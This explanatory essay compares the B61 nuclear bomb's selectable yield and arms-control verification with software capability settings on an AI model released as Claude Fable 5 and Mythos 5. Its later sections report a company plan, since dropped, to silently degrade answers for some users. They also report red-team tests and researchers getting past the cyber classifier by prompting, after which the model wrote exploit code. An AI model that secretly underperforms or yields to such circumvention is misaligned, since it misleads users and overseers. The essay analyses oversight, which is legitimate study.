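# One AI model with several capability settings, compared with the selectable yield of the B61 bomb

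## What is the B61's selectable yield, and what is its counterpart in an AI model?

The B61 is an American nuclear bomb dropped from aircraft. Most versions are about 3.6 metres long and weigh a little over 300 kilograms, and the bomb has been in service since 1968. On almost every version, someone can choose among several yields, or explosive energies, before use. The lowest equals about 300 tons of TNT, and the highest, on some versions, more than 300,000 tons. This feature is called selectable yield, or informally "dial-a-yield".

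AI companies now do something that looks similar when they train one model and release it at more than one level of capability, with software determining which level a customer gets. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bomb is worth comparing because it is a dangerous machine with a setting usually described as one a person had to reach by hand, though that description is only partly right. We need to know how the setting worked in practice to judge whether a physical setting of that sort offers anything a software setting does not, who could check either one, and what each would cost.

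### Why one bomb has several yields

Weapons designers measure yield in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 had a yield of about 15 kilotons, roughly fifty times the lowest setting on a B61.

Work on the B61 began in the early 1960s, when the Air Force and the Navy both wanted a light bomb that fast jets could carry. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico built the first prototypes in 1963. One official reason for the programme was to simplify the inventory by replacing the lower-yield versions of two older bombs, the B28 and the B43, with a single new one. Every type of nuclear weapon needs its own parts, inspections and trained crews, so a design that covers several yields saves a good deal of work over its decades in service.

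The United States has since developed the bomb in numbered versions called Mods, so "B61-12" means Mod 12. The numbers run from 0 to 13, though a few never reached production. According to TWZ's *Get To Know America’s Long Serving B61 Family Of Nuclear Bombs*, a history from a defence news site, the "strategic" versions for large targets and the "tactical" versions for smaller ones differed little except in their available yields.

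The wish for fewer types of bomb also shaped the current B61. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which builds American warheads, describes the B61-12 in its fact sheet *B61-12 Life Extension Program* (2023) as the replacement for three older versions, the B61-3, -4 and -7. The new bomb has a guided tail, and the agency argues that better accuracy makes up for a large reduction in yield.

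The other reason is that a selectable yield lets the people who plan a strike match the explosion to the target. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *B61 Gravity Bomb* describes the weapon as a source of "tailorable military options" for the national leadership. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) notes that the B61-12's accuracy lets planners pick lower yields for existing targets and so reduce the damage around them. Critics worry that reducing the harm may make an attack more likely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Video Shows Earth-Penetrating Capability of B61-12 Nuclear Bomb* argues that if a low setting produces less fallout, an attack becomes more attractive to military planners and less controversial for politicians. Nobody has ever used a B61 in war, so this worry cannot be tested against experience, but it does not depend on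 any technical detail of the bomb.

A range of yields removes the need for a second weapon only up to the highest yield in the range. The B61-12 was to replace the B61-7, whose highest yield is about seven times greater. In 2023 the Pentagon announced that it would build a small part of the planned run of about 480 B61-12s as a new high-yield version, the B61-13. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center says the new version is for "certain harder and large-area military targets".

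### The published figures

The United States government keeps the exact yields secret. Every published figure is an outside estimate or a reported value, and TWZ warns that open sources often disagree. The figures below are commonly cited.

| Version | Published yield, in kilotons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| B61-0 and B61-1 | 10 to 300 | TWZ |
| B61-2 | 10 to 150 | TWZ |
| B61-3 | 0.3, 1.5, 5, 10, 45, 60, 80 or 170 | TWZ |
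| B61-4 | 0.3 to 50 | TWZ |
| B61-7 | Highest setting 340 to 360 | TWZ |
| B61-10 | 0.3 to 80 | TWZ |
| B61-11 | One yield, 340 to 400 | TWZ |
| B61-12 | 0.3, 1.5, 10 or 50 | Federation of American Scientists |
| B61-13 | Highest setting close to 360 | Kristensen and colleagues |

Sources usually list four yield settings for the B61-10: 0.3, 5, 10 and 80 kilotons. Popular descriptions of "dial-a-yield" tend to use this version of the bomb.

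The published yields for the B61-12 are uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, lists the bomb's four settings as 0.3, 1.5, 10 and 50 kilotons. The bomb derives from the B61-4 warhead, and Hans Kristensen, who directs the Federation's work on nuclear arsenals, lists that warhead's settings in *B61-12* as 0.3, 5, 10 and 50 kilotons. The two lists differ only in the second setting. The difference may reflect a real change, since congressional auditors disclosed in 2011 that the military had asked for "a different yield" in the new bomb. Kristensen could not tell whether that meant a new lower option or a higher maximum. One of the lists may also be wrong.

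Kristensen and colleagues base their estimates on government documents, budget papers, press reports and satellite images, which they check against one another, and on private conversations with officials where possible. Their estimate of the arsenal's size was close: they put it at 3,708 warheads for September 2023, and the government later released the true number, 3,748. The government has never released figures that would allow a similar check of the yield estimates. The published sources also overlap, so agreement among them provides little independent confirmation. The same small group at the Federation writes the annual survey of American forces, and two of its members, Kristensen and Korda (2026), wrote the corresponding chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *World nuclear forces*. That chapter states that its figures "contain some uncertainties".

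The estimate of the B61-13's maximum yield is based on the B61-7's. TWZ's *Far More Powerful B61-13 Guided Nuclear Bomb Variant Joins U.S. Stockpile* (2025) reports that the government has said the two will be in line, and outside observers put the B61-7's highest setting at 340 to 360 kilotons.

Unlike the rest of the family, the B61-11 appears to have only one yield. It has been in service since 1997 and is designed for deeply buried bunkers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B61 Thermonuclear Bomb* and the Federation of American Scientists' *Capabilities of B61-12 Nuclear Bomb Increase Further* both give it a single yield of 400 kilotons. TWZ's article on the B61-13 says that all versions have selectable yields, but that looks like a loose generalisation, because TWZ's longer history of the family describes the B61-11 as having a single yield. Kristensen and colleagues still count the B61-11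 in the American stockpile in 2026.

### Who sets the yield, and when

Several people help determine the yield of a given bomb. The designers fix the possible yields when they build a version. Planners choose one for a particular target, and only the president can authorise the weapon's use. Someone then has to set the bomb to the chosen yield.

In the popular account, a member of the ground crew sets the B61's yield by opening the casing and turning a dial inside it as the crew loads the bomb onto the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's word for the yield options, "preselectable", fits this account. The account appeals to anyone who wants a dangerous machine to have a dependable lower setting, because neither the pilot nor a distant headquarters could change the yield after takeoff.

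The account is true of some bombs on some aircraft, but not of the whole B61 family. TWZ reports that crews could set the yield in flight on the B61-3 and B61-4, which for decades were the versions meant for fighter aircraft. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site on the history of these weapons, also lists in-flight yield selection, by turning a dial, among the B61's features. The B61-12 has now replaced both versions, and the public knows less about how it is handled. Before it entered service, TWZ wrote that personnel on the ground would "almost certainly" be able to lower its yield, which is a well-informed expectation rather than a report of what crews do.

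So the B61's yield could be reset, and people did not always set it by hand on the ground. Where a ground crew set it with a dial, the same crew could turn the dial back. A bomb that returned with its aircraft still had its full range of yields and could be set differently the next day. A low setting limited the yield only until someone with access changed it. In all of these accounts, however, the person who sets the yield is beside the bomb or aboard the aircraft that carries it.

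### Weights, servers and capability settings

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights until the model gives useful answers. To answer a user's request, a computer combines the request with the weights in a long calculation. The weights stay the same from one answer to the next. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

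A company can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Customers see only the responses, and the company decides how to process each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the customer. The company can also share the weights, usually by publishing them for anyone to download. Users of a model with open weights can run it on their own machines, remove any controls the company placed around it, and train it further to change how it behaves.

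Capability here means what a model can do on a kind of task when a competent user tries to get it done. A model that writes poor computer code for a beginner but excellent code for an engineer who knows how to ask therefore has the capability to write excellent code. A capability setting is a choice, made at release or later, that changes what a given user can get from one underlying model.

Companies have several ways to make such a choice without altering the model's weights. They can add a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them, such as those that seem to concern biological weapons. The company's software may refuse a blocked request or pass it to a weaker model to answer, which is called fallback. Companies can also change the effort setting, which controls how much computation the model uses on an answer. More computation often brings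 better results on hard problems. A company can apply these controls to some customers and lift them for others, such as security researchers it has vetted.

A capability setting is the counterpart of selectable yield because in both cases one design is built once and the choice comes later. A small model with weights of its own is a different product from a large one, though companies often sell the two under the same brand name and customers may easily mistake the small one for a setting. The two models are related roughly as one version of the B61 is to another, and no setting will turn the small model into the large one.

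### Software settings, physical settings and permanent limits

A software setting is one that a command changes, possibly from far away and for every copy at once. A home broadband connection is an everyday example. The cable can carry data faster than the customer's plan allows, and the provider limits the speed with a command from its own offices. If the customer pays more, the provider raises the speed within minutes without sending a technician. It can do the same for one house or for every house in the country.

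A physical setting is one that only a person with access to the object can change, and that person can usually undo the change. For example, many cars have a child lock on the rear doors, a small lever on the edge of the door that stops a child from opening it from inside. A parent has to open the door to move the lever, and can move it back just as easily.

A limit is "permanent" here if undoing it takes rebuilding or, for an AI model, retraining. A bicycle with a single gear has a permanent limit because it has no lever for changing gear, and a rider who wants more gears has to rebuild the wheel.

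The B61's selectable yield is a physical setting. It closely resembles the child lock when ground crews set it at loading. The resemblance is weaker for bombs that crews could set in flight, since a pilot cannot reach a weapon under the wing and has to use the aircraft's controls. But the pilot still has to be aboard, and the choice affects only what that aircraft carries.

Each version of the B61 also has a permanent limit at the top of its range. A crew cannot get 360 kilotons out of a B61-12 if its highest setting is 50, and the United States had to start building the B61-13 to have that yield in a modern bomb. The B61-11 has a single yield, and its crew likewise cannot choose a lower one. Changing such a limit requires rebuilding the weapon, as happened with the B61-10. Designers had adapted the B61-4 warhead for the Pershing II missile, and after a 1987 treaty banned the missile, the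 government rebuilt the warheads as bombs. TWZ estimates that the highest yield was 50 kilotons in the B61-4 and the missile, and 80 in the B61-10. If those estimates are right, the rebuilding raised the limit by more than half.

Capability settings on a model that runs on a company's servers are all software settings. This is the largest difference from the bomb, partly because of scale. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 100 B61-12s are at six bases in five European countries. Crews at each base would have to change the setting on one bomb at a time. An AI company can change the setting for millions of customers with one edit, and can run the same weights at two levels at once for two different people. This speed helps the company tighten a setting that it finds was too permissive, but it also lets an employee who makes a mistake, an intruder in the company's systems, or managers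 who change their minds alter a setting just as quickly.

The two settings also serve different people. A lower yield is an option for the bomb's owner, who keeps the higher ones. A lower capability setting is usually a restriction that a company places on its customers, who cannot change it, while the company keeps the full model for itself. Once the company publishes the weights, the classifier and the fallback remain on its servers, and the person who downloads the model decides how to run it. To remain in effect, a limit must then be in the weights themselves, and it lasts only until someone with the skill and computing power retrains them.

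## Who could check a weapon's setting, and what made a physical limit credible?

The usual argument for a physical setting is that people can inspect it, since someone who opens a bomb's casing can read the dial inside. The strength of this argument depends on who needs convincing. The ground crew can read the dial, and a general at headquarters has to rely on the crew's report, but a planner in Moscow can't see the dial or rely on the crew.

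### The crew and its commanders

The claim about the dial is largely true for people who handle the weapon directly. A crew that sets a B61 at loading can check the setting before the aircraft leaves. American rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, so a second trained person should be there to notice a mistake. A pilot who sets the yield in flight has to rely on the aircraft's controls, which is a weaker check.

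Commanders learn the setting from a report, so they rely on the people who inspected the weapon. In August 2007 an Air Force crew at Minot, in North Dakota, loaded six cruise missiles with real warheads onto a B-52 bomber, believing the warheads were dummies. Several people were supposed to check, but none did so properly. The bomber flew to Louisiana, where a ground crew found the error about 36 hours after the missiles had left storage. The error didn't involve yield, but it shows how an easy inspection can fail when everyone assumes that someone else has done it.

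A setting that commanders trust may also change what they are willing to do. In *General Cartwright Confirms B61-12 Bomb "Could Be More Useable"*, Kristensen quotes at length from a television interview about the B61-12 with James Cartwright, a retired general who once led US Strategic Command. Cartwright asked whether lowering the yield, and with it the likely fallout, would make the bomb more usable in the eyes of a president, and answered that "it likely could be more usable". Norton Schwartz, a former Air Force chief of staff, had said in 2014 that better accuracy and lower yield were together "a desired military capability". Kristensen contrasts both remarks with the official 2010 policy that programmes to extend the life of old warheads would not provide new military capabilities.

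Cartwright was judging how leaders might think, and no president has faced the choice. His judgement still carries weight because he had commanded these forces and because critics of the bomb had argued the same from outside. It also depends on the president trusting the setting, since a president who doubted that the bomb was on its low setting would have no reason to find it more usable. Inspection by the owner's crew can therefore make an attack easier to order without reassuring the country under attack.

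### What an adversary could see

By the end of the Cold War, each side could see much of the other's forces. In 1989 a Soviet general, Alexander Maksimov, told a military newspaper that satellites could make out details of 20 to 30 centimetres, enough to tell whether a B-1 bomber was carrying missiles. The interview appears in *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Satellite cameras cannot show a dial inside a bomb's casing, or the bomb itself when it is in a vault or a closed weapons bay.

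A foreign planner who sees an aircraft that may carry a B61 cannot estimate the chosen yield until after the explosion, so the planner has to allow for every yield the bomb can produce, including the highest.

No arms control agreement between Washington and Moscow obliged either side to declare the yield selected on a weapon or let the other side check it. Two treaties of the 1970s set a limit of 150 kilotons on underground explosions, but not on bombs in storage. Instruments in other countries can detect and roughly measure such explosions. Negotiators mostly preferred to limit things they could count. In *Breakout*, a secret draft of the 1970s that the government released in 2025, Harris quotes the US arms control agency's view that the number of launchers "is easier to monitor than a limitation on the type of warhead".

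The B61s at European bases fell outside these limits because the treaties covered only long-range forces. The long-range bombers that carry B61s did count under New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. The parties counted the warheads actually on each missile, but they counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

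A bomber can carry a maximum of 16 to 20 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026). But neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so an inspector would have found none to count. The negotiators therefore picked a number, which the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) describes as arbitrary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance* calls the 45 bomber weapons in the American count for 2022 "fake". The actual bombs were in storage, where the treaty neither limited nor tracked them, so the parties were very unlikely to ask about their yield settings.

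Missile inspections came closer to the weapons. Several times a year, inspectors could choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. Their hosts could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors could still count them. An inspector would learn that a missile carried four warheads, for example, but not what kind they were.

### A permanent low yield that nobody outside can see

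An adversary might find a low yield more convincing if nobody could raise it. The W76-2, a warhead for the Trident missiles that American submarines carry, is a test of that idea. The Navy first sent it to sea at the end of 2019. Its makers fixed its yield before deployment, and a submarine's crew cannot change it. Outside estimates put the yield at 5 to 8 kilotons, compared with about 90 for the W76-1, the standard version from which the W76-2 derives.

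That is a permanent limit in the sense used here, but outsiders cannot see it. The warhead travels on the same missile as larger warheads, launched from the same submarines. A radar operator who detects a Trident launched from the Atlantic cannot tell whether it carries one small warhead or several large ones.

Critics based their case on this, which the political scientist Vipin Narang called the "discrimination problem" in 2018. Russia's leaders would have only minutes to decide how to respond, and they might respond as if the attack were larger than it was. The United States could set off a single explosion of a few kilotons and receive a full nuclear strike in return. Critics added that the United States already had low-yield weapons for aircraft, including the B61, and that another would make a president more willing to use them.

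The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy argued that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon in a regional war, believing that the United States would not respond with a much larger one. Aircraft carrying low-yield bombs might arrive slowly or fail to get through air defences, whereas a submarine's missile would arrive quickly. On this view, the W76-2 makes nuclear war less likely by removing any advantage from a limited first strike. Supporters answered the discrimination problem by arguing that Russia would see one or two missiles instead of hundreds, and could wait because so small an attack could not destroy its ability to retaliate.

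Both sides of this debate accept that Russia could not see the yield. Supporters rely instead on the number of missiles, which Russia's early-warning system can observe. The two sides disagree about whether leaders under attack would find that number reassuring enough to wait. In April 2020 the Russian foreign ministry said that Russia would regard any attack with an American submarine-launched missile as nuclear aggression, whatever the warhead. Russia has an interest in saying so, since the threat may deter a launch, and nobody knows what its leaders would do. But although the limit is permanent, Russia, the government that most needed convincing, has made no public concession in response.

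A submarine can also carry both kinds of warhead. Even if Russia believed everything the United States said about the W76-2, it would still not know which warhead was on a particular missile.

### Differences that show from outside

When governments could not see how the other side had equipped a weapon, they generally counted it at its maximum capability. Under the 1991 START treaty, the forerunner of New START, a missile of most types counted as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had ever tested on that type, even if it carried fewer. An owner who wanted a lower count had to give the other side a reason to believe it.

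The SALT II treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, limited the number of heavy bombers. Both countries also flew aircraft of the same basic types for other work, such as refuelling. The negotiators agreed that such an aircraft would not count toward the limit if it had "functionally related observable differences" from the bomber. These are features that another country can see with its own satellites and other instruments, and that indicate whether the aircraft can perform a heavy bomber's mission.

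The definition requires the difference to be visible from a distance and to relate to what the aircraft can do. Different paint would meet only the first requirement. An aircraft built without a bomb bay would come much closer to meeting both, because it could not drop bombs from a bay and its owner could not add one overnight.

The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, a type Americans called the Bison, as tankers. The bomber version counted as a heavy bomber. SALT II gave the Soviet Union six months from the treaty's entry into force to give the tankers differences showing that they could not do a bomber's job. The US Senate never approved the treaty, so the six months never began. The treaty's definition of such differences still shows what each government was prepared to believe.

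SALT II had a looser standard for distinguishing current heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles from those without them, accepting any externally visible difference. The United States fitted its missile-carrying B-52Gs with a rounded fairing where the wing meets the body. The fairing didn't affect whether the aircraft could launch a missile, so it was a reliable label only if the owner applied it honestly or the other side had another way to check.

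START went further and made countries destroy much of what they wanted to remove from the count. To eliminate a bomber, a country had to cut off its tail, separate its wings and cut the remaining body in two, away from the joints where workers could have reassembled it. The United States did this to hundreds of B-52s in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for satellites to photograph.

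Destroying a bomber is convincing, but it isn't an option for an owner who wants to keep the aircraft for conventional bombing. START also allowed countries to convert bombers to non-nuclear use. Before the treaty was finished, the Office of Technology Assessment saw that conversion would be hard to verify, because the equipment that determines what a bomber can carry may not show up in a satellite picture. Inspectors might need to visit, and it would help if each country kept its nuclear and conventional bombers at different bases. Even then, the office warned, a country could fly its conventional bombers to a nuclear base and convert them quickly. The office thought there would be little temptation to do this, because START already let bombers carry many more weapons than were counted under the treaty.

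### The New START conversion dispute

By 2010 both countries wanted something cheaper than cutting up aircraft. The Congressional Research Service explains that New START's rules for removing a weapon from the count were far less demanding than START's. The parties worried less about cheating than their predecessors had and more about continuing to cooperate. A country could convert a bomber by a listed method or one of its own. The other country could ask for a demonstration but had no right to reject the method.

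The United States used this freedom to meet the limits without giving up many submarines or bombers. The Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines by removing equipment needed for launch and sealing the tubes, which took 56 tubes off the count. The Air Force altered 41 B-52H bombers so that they could carry only conventional weapons. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) reports that 30 of them stayed in the active fleet, 10 went into long-term storage and one was lost in an accident. None of the 41 was a B61 carrier by then. *B-52 Bomber No Longer Delivers Nuclear Gravity Bombs* (Kristensen) reports that planners had apparently stopped assigning nuclear gravity bombs to the B-52 by 2010, and its nuclear weapon is now a cruise missile.

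In February 2018, on the day both countries had to be within the limits, Russia objected that it could not confirm that the tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use. It argued that the Navy could reverse the work on the tubes by putting the missing equipment back and unsealing the covers. For the bombers, the problem was with changes inside the aircraft. According to Scappatura and Tanter, Russian inspectors could follow the agreed procedure but could not confirm by eye that the change was irreversible.

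The United States did not deny that the tubes could go back into service, but it answered that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible. It had shown Russia the converted equipment, and while the treaty lasted, Russian inspectors could return to check that nothing had changed.

The text required a conversion to be done in a way that let the other country confirm the result, which supported Russia, but it gave no right to reject a method, which supported the United States. The United States fell short if "confirm" means that the other side must end up satisfied. It had a good case, at least while inspections continued, if the other side only had to have a fair chance to look.

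The parties had accepted a reversible conversion elsewhere in the same treaty. The United States had turned four other Trident submarines into carriers of conventional cruise missiles without removing their missile compartments. Russia received an initial exhibition of each submarine. It could then make six repeat inspections over the life of the treaty, with no more than two of any one submarine, to confirm that nobody had converted the tubes back.

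While the B-52 conversions were under way, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the conventional aircraft would be identifiable from outside, to make Russia's monitoring easier. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* describes the difference today as a pair of prominent antennas on the rear of the nuclear-capable aircraft. An inspector could tell the two kinds of B-52 apart at a glance, but had more trouble establishing that an aircraft without the antennas could not carry a nuclear weapon.

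Despite the quarrel, the two countries extended the treaty for five years in 2021. But in March 2020, because of the pandemic, both sides had paused the inspections that the American answer depended on, and inspections never resumed. According to *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023), Russia barred inspections in August 2022, called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission that November, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. It accused the United States of a "material breach" over the same 56 tubes and 41 bombers. The State Department replied that it had held the exhibitions and that Russia could examine the converted equipment as the treaty allowed. It also accused Russia of breaking the treaty by refusing inspections.

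The conversions were probably not the main reason for the suspension. Bugos identifies American support for Ukraine as President Putin's chief grievance and cites analysts who saw the move as political. The technical complaint may still have been valid, and a government looking for a reason to leave an agreement will find one more easily if the other side's limits are hard to verify.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, and the United States and Russia had not negotiated a successor. Putin had offered to keep to the numerical limits for another year, without inspections, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association.

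Plans for the period after the treaty showed how reversible the conversions were. *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) reported the Air Force's estimate for about 30 aircraft, or roughly $150,000 each. An official in the bomber programme called the work "relatively easy". Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, objected that it would add to the cost of keeping old bombers flying. Congress nevertheless authorized the Air Force to begin the work within 30 days of the treaty's end and finish by the end of 2029. After the treaty expired, the Air Force told TWZ that it could make every B-52 nuclear-capable if the president ordered it.

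Reopening the submarine tubes looks harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that a July 2025 law set aside $62 million for the work, available from March 2026. That is a little over $1 million a tube if it covers all 56. The Federation expects the job to take at least several months and possibly years, while TWZ says it is unclear how much effort is needed. Russia was therefore right that the United States could reverse the conversions, although, as the United States said, it had never promised to make them irreversible.

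### Visibility, time to reverse and detection

These cases involved three properties of a limit: who can see that it is in force, how long its owner would need to reverse it, and whether anyone else would notice the reversal. A limit can have one of these properties without the others. All three matter for any limit that one party asks another to trust, including a software setting on an AI model.

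| Limit | Who can see it | Time to reverse it | Would the other side notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B61 on a low setting | The crew, and commanders through reports | Short enough to do at loading, or on some versions in flight | No |
| Low yield of the W76-2 | Its owner | Long for the warhead, but the Navy can load a different one in port | Probably not |
| Conventional-only B-52 | Satellites see the outside, inspectors somewhat more | Under four years for 30 aircraft, on Congress's timetable | Probably, if the antennas return |
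| Sealed Trident tube | Inspectors during visits | Several months to years | Likely with inspections, doubtful without them |
| Bomber cut up under START | Anyone with a good satellite | Building a new bomber would be easier | Yes |

How long a limit takes to reverse matters mainly in comparison with how long the reversal takes to detect. In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment found broad agreement in Washington, with some dissent, that checks on a treaty should at least reveal any militarily significant violation early enough to respond. A reversible limit can meet that standard. If restoring a submarine's tubes takes a year and inspectors come every few months, the other side has time to protest or prepare. A dial doesn't meet it, because its owner can turn it far faster than anyone abroad could detect the change.

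The scale of a reversal also affects how much warning the other side needs. Restoring 30 B-52s would have added only 30 warheads under New START's counting rule, but each B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so the real capacity would have grown by 600. Scappatura and Tanter point out that the United States has only about 500 such missiles for the whole fleet, so for the next few years extra bombers would matter less than the figure of 600 suggests. The Federation of American Scientists regards the bombers that are already nuclear-capable as the quickest way to deploy more weapons, since crews could load them with weapons stored at their bases within days or weeks. This requires no conversion, and the treaty's rules never prevented it.

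Detection depended on access, which either government could withdraw without touching a weapon. The sealed tubes were in the same condition in 2023 as in 2018, but Russia had less reason for confidence in them because its inspectors had not visited for three years. The United States had the same problem with Russian missiles, though its own instruments made up for part of the loss. In its report for 2024, the State Department concluded that Russia may have gone slightly over the warhead limit for part of the year. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the department made this assessment without on-site inspection.

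There is little sign that inspectors will return soon. In August 2026, half a year after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow and Washington were holding no talks on the subject. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, says the leaders of Russia, China and the United States agreed at Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such a general statement gives no one the right to inspect a launch tube. Researchers at the Federation and at Princeton have proposed that countries cooperate to make their missile launchers and bombers easier to count by satellite, without inspectors. That could work for objects as large as a bomber or a silo, but the yield selected on a bomb would remain hidden.

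## How do AI companies already ship one model at several capability levels, and has it held?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model under two names. It sold Claude Fable 5 to the general public and reserved Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure. Both have the same weights, but software on Anthropic's servers withholds more of the model's abilities from Fable's users than from Mythos's. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both, after learning that researchers had found a way past some of that software.

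### Why Anthropic split the model

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, software flaws that an attacker could use. It was also good at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. Defenders need the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic gave the model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It ran this release through a programme called Project Glasswing.

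Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement for Fable 5 that it had always hoped to offer this level of capability to everyone once it could reliably prevent misuse, and that its safeguards were now strong enough. Organisations with access to the Preview could move to Mythos 5. Anthropic also planned a version of the same model for biologists, with a different safeguard lifted.

| Version at launch | Cybersecurity safeguard | Biology and chemistry safeguard | Who could use it |
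|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | On | On | Anyone |
| Mythos 5 for cyber defenders | Lifted | On | Project Glasswing partners |
| Mythos 5 for biologists (planned) | On | Lifted | A small number of life science researchers |

Anthropic can use its settings to raise one kind of capability while holding another down, so a biologist and a security engineer can each have abilities the other lacks. The B61's yields, by contrast, run along a single scale from low to high.

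Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. A customer needs Anthropic's approval to raise the setting and can't just pay for it, as a household can with a broadband plan.

### What happens to a request

Classifiers on Anthropic's servers screen both the questions people send to Fable 5 and the model's answers. In cybersecurity, they look for requests to exploit software flaws and for help with other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network or moving from one machine to the next. In biology and chemistry, they caught most requests of any kind at launch. They also look for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

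The full model, Fable 5, answers unless a classifier reacts. If one does, the software passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, which answers instead. The user sees a notice of the switch. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal.

So on a blocked topic, the customer gets a different model with its own weights. CyberScoop, a security news site, noted that Opus 4.8 still offers impressive help with cybersecurity, though other models can match it. Anthropic had found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 was "generally much less capable than Mythos Preview". How much capability the low setting withholds depends on which weaker model the company uses for it, and Anthropic has since changed that model for some topics.

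Anthropic applied such a broad safeguard to biology because it was no longer sure that its older one, which had long blocked a small set of questions about biological weapons, was enough. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapies, the model beat specialised systems without being trained for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

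Besides using classifiers, Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and searches past conversations for patterns of misuse. To support those searches, it began keeping all business traffic on these models for 30 days, which some customers disliked. The difference between Fable and Mythos comes from the classifiers, not the training, because the two models share the same weights. The abilities that the classifiers block remain in those weights.

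Anthropic originally planned to run one safeguard silently, to hinder people who used Fable 5 to develop rival frontier models. Fable 5 would keep answering their requests, but the software would make its answers less effective without telling them. Users knew about this plan only because Anthropic disclosed it in the system card, the technical report it publishes with each model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, quoted the relevant passage. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an angry public reaction, it dropped the plan within two days and recorded in the system card's list of changes that these requests would now fall back to an Opus model, as with the other safeguards.

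### Test results at launch

According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions in early use involved no fallback, and in those sessions the model performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. That figure averages over all users, most of whom never ask about viruses or exploits, so it is a poor guide to the experience of the people the safeguards affect most. A working biologist would have met the fallback constantly, because the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked, as Anthropic acknowledged that August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

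Anthropic also reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in those tests, so the result reflects what an ordinary user would get. In a separate test, an outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, both directly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. Anthropic also ran a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders who find weaknesses. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour.

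The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief period with the system. This deserves more weight than the 1,000 hours of testing without one, because it shows how far a skilled team could get quickly. Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

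### The suspension of June 2026

Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguard by prompting it in a particular way. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The researchers' report reached the US government.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The company had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that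 the Commerce Department sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic's software could tell a question about viruses from one about tax, and an approved organisation from an ordinary customer, but the order depended on users' nationality. The company had no reliable way to check that as users connected, so it cut off everyone, including vetted American defenders with access to Mythos 5. Businesses that had built either model into their own products had to find out where they used it, because an internal tool might automatically send it requests on behalf of a foreign employee.

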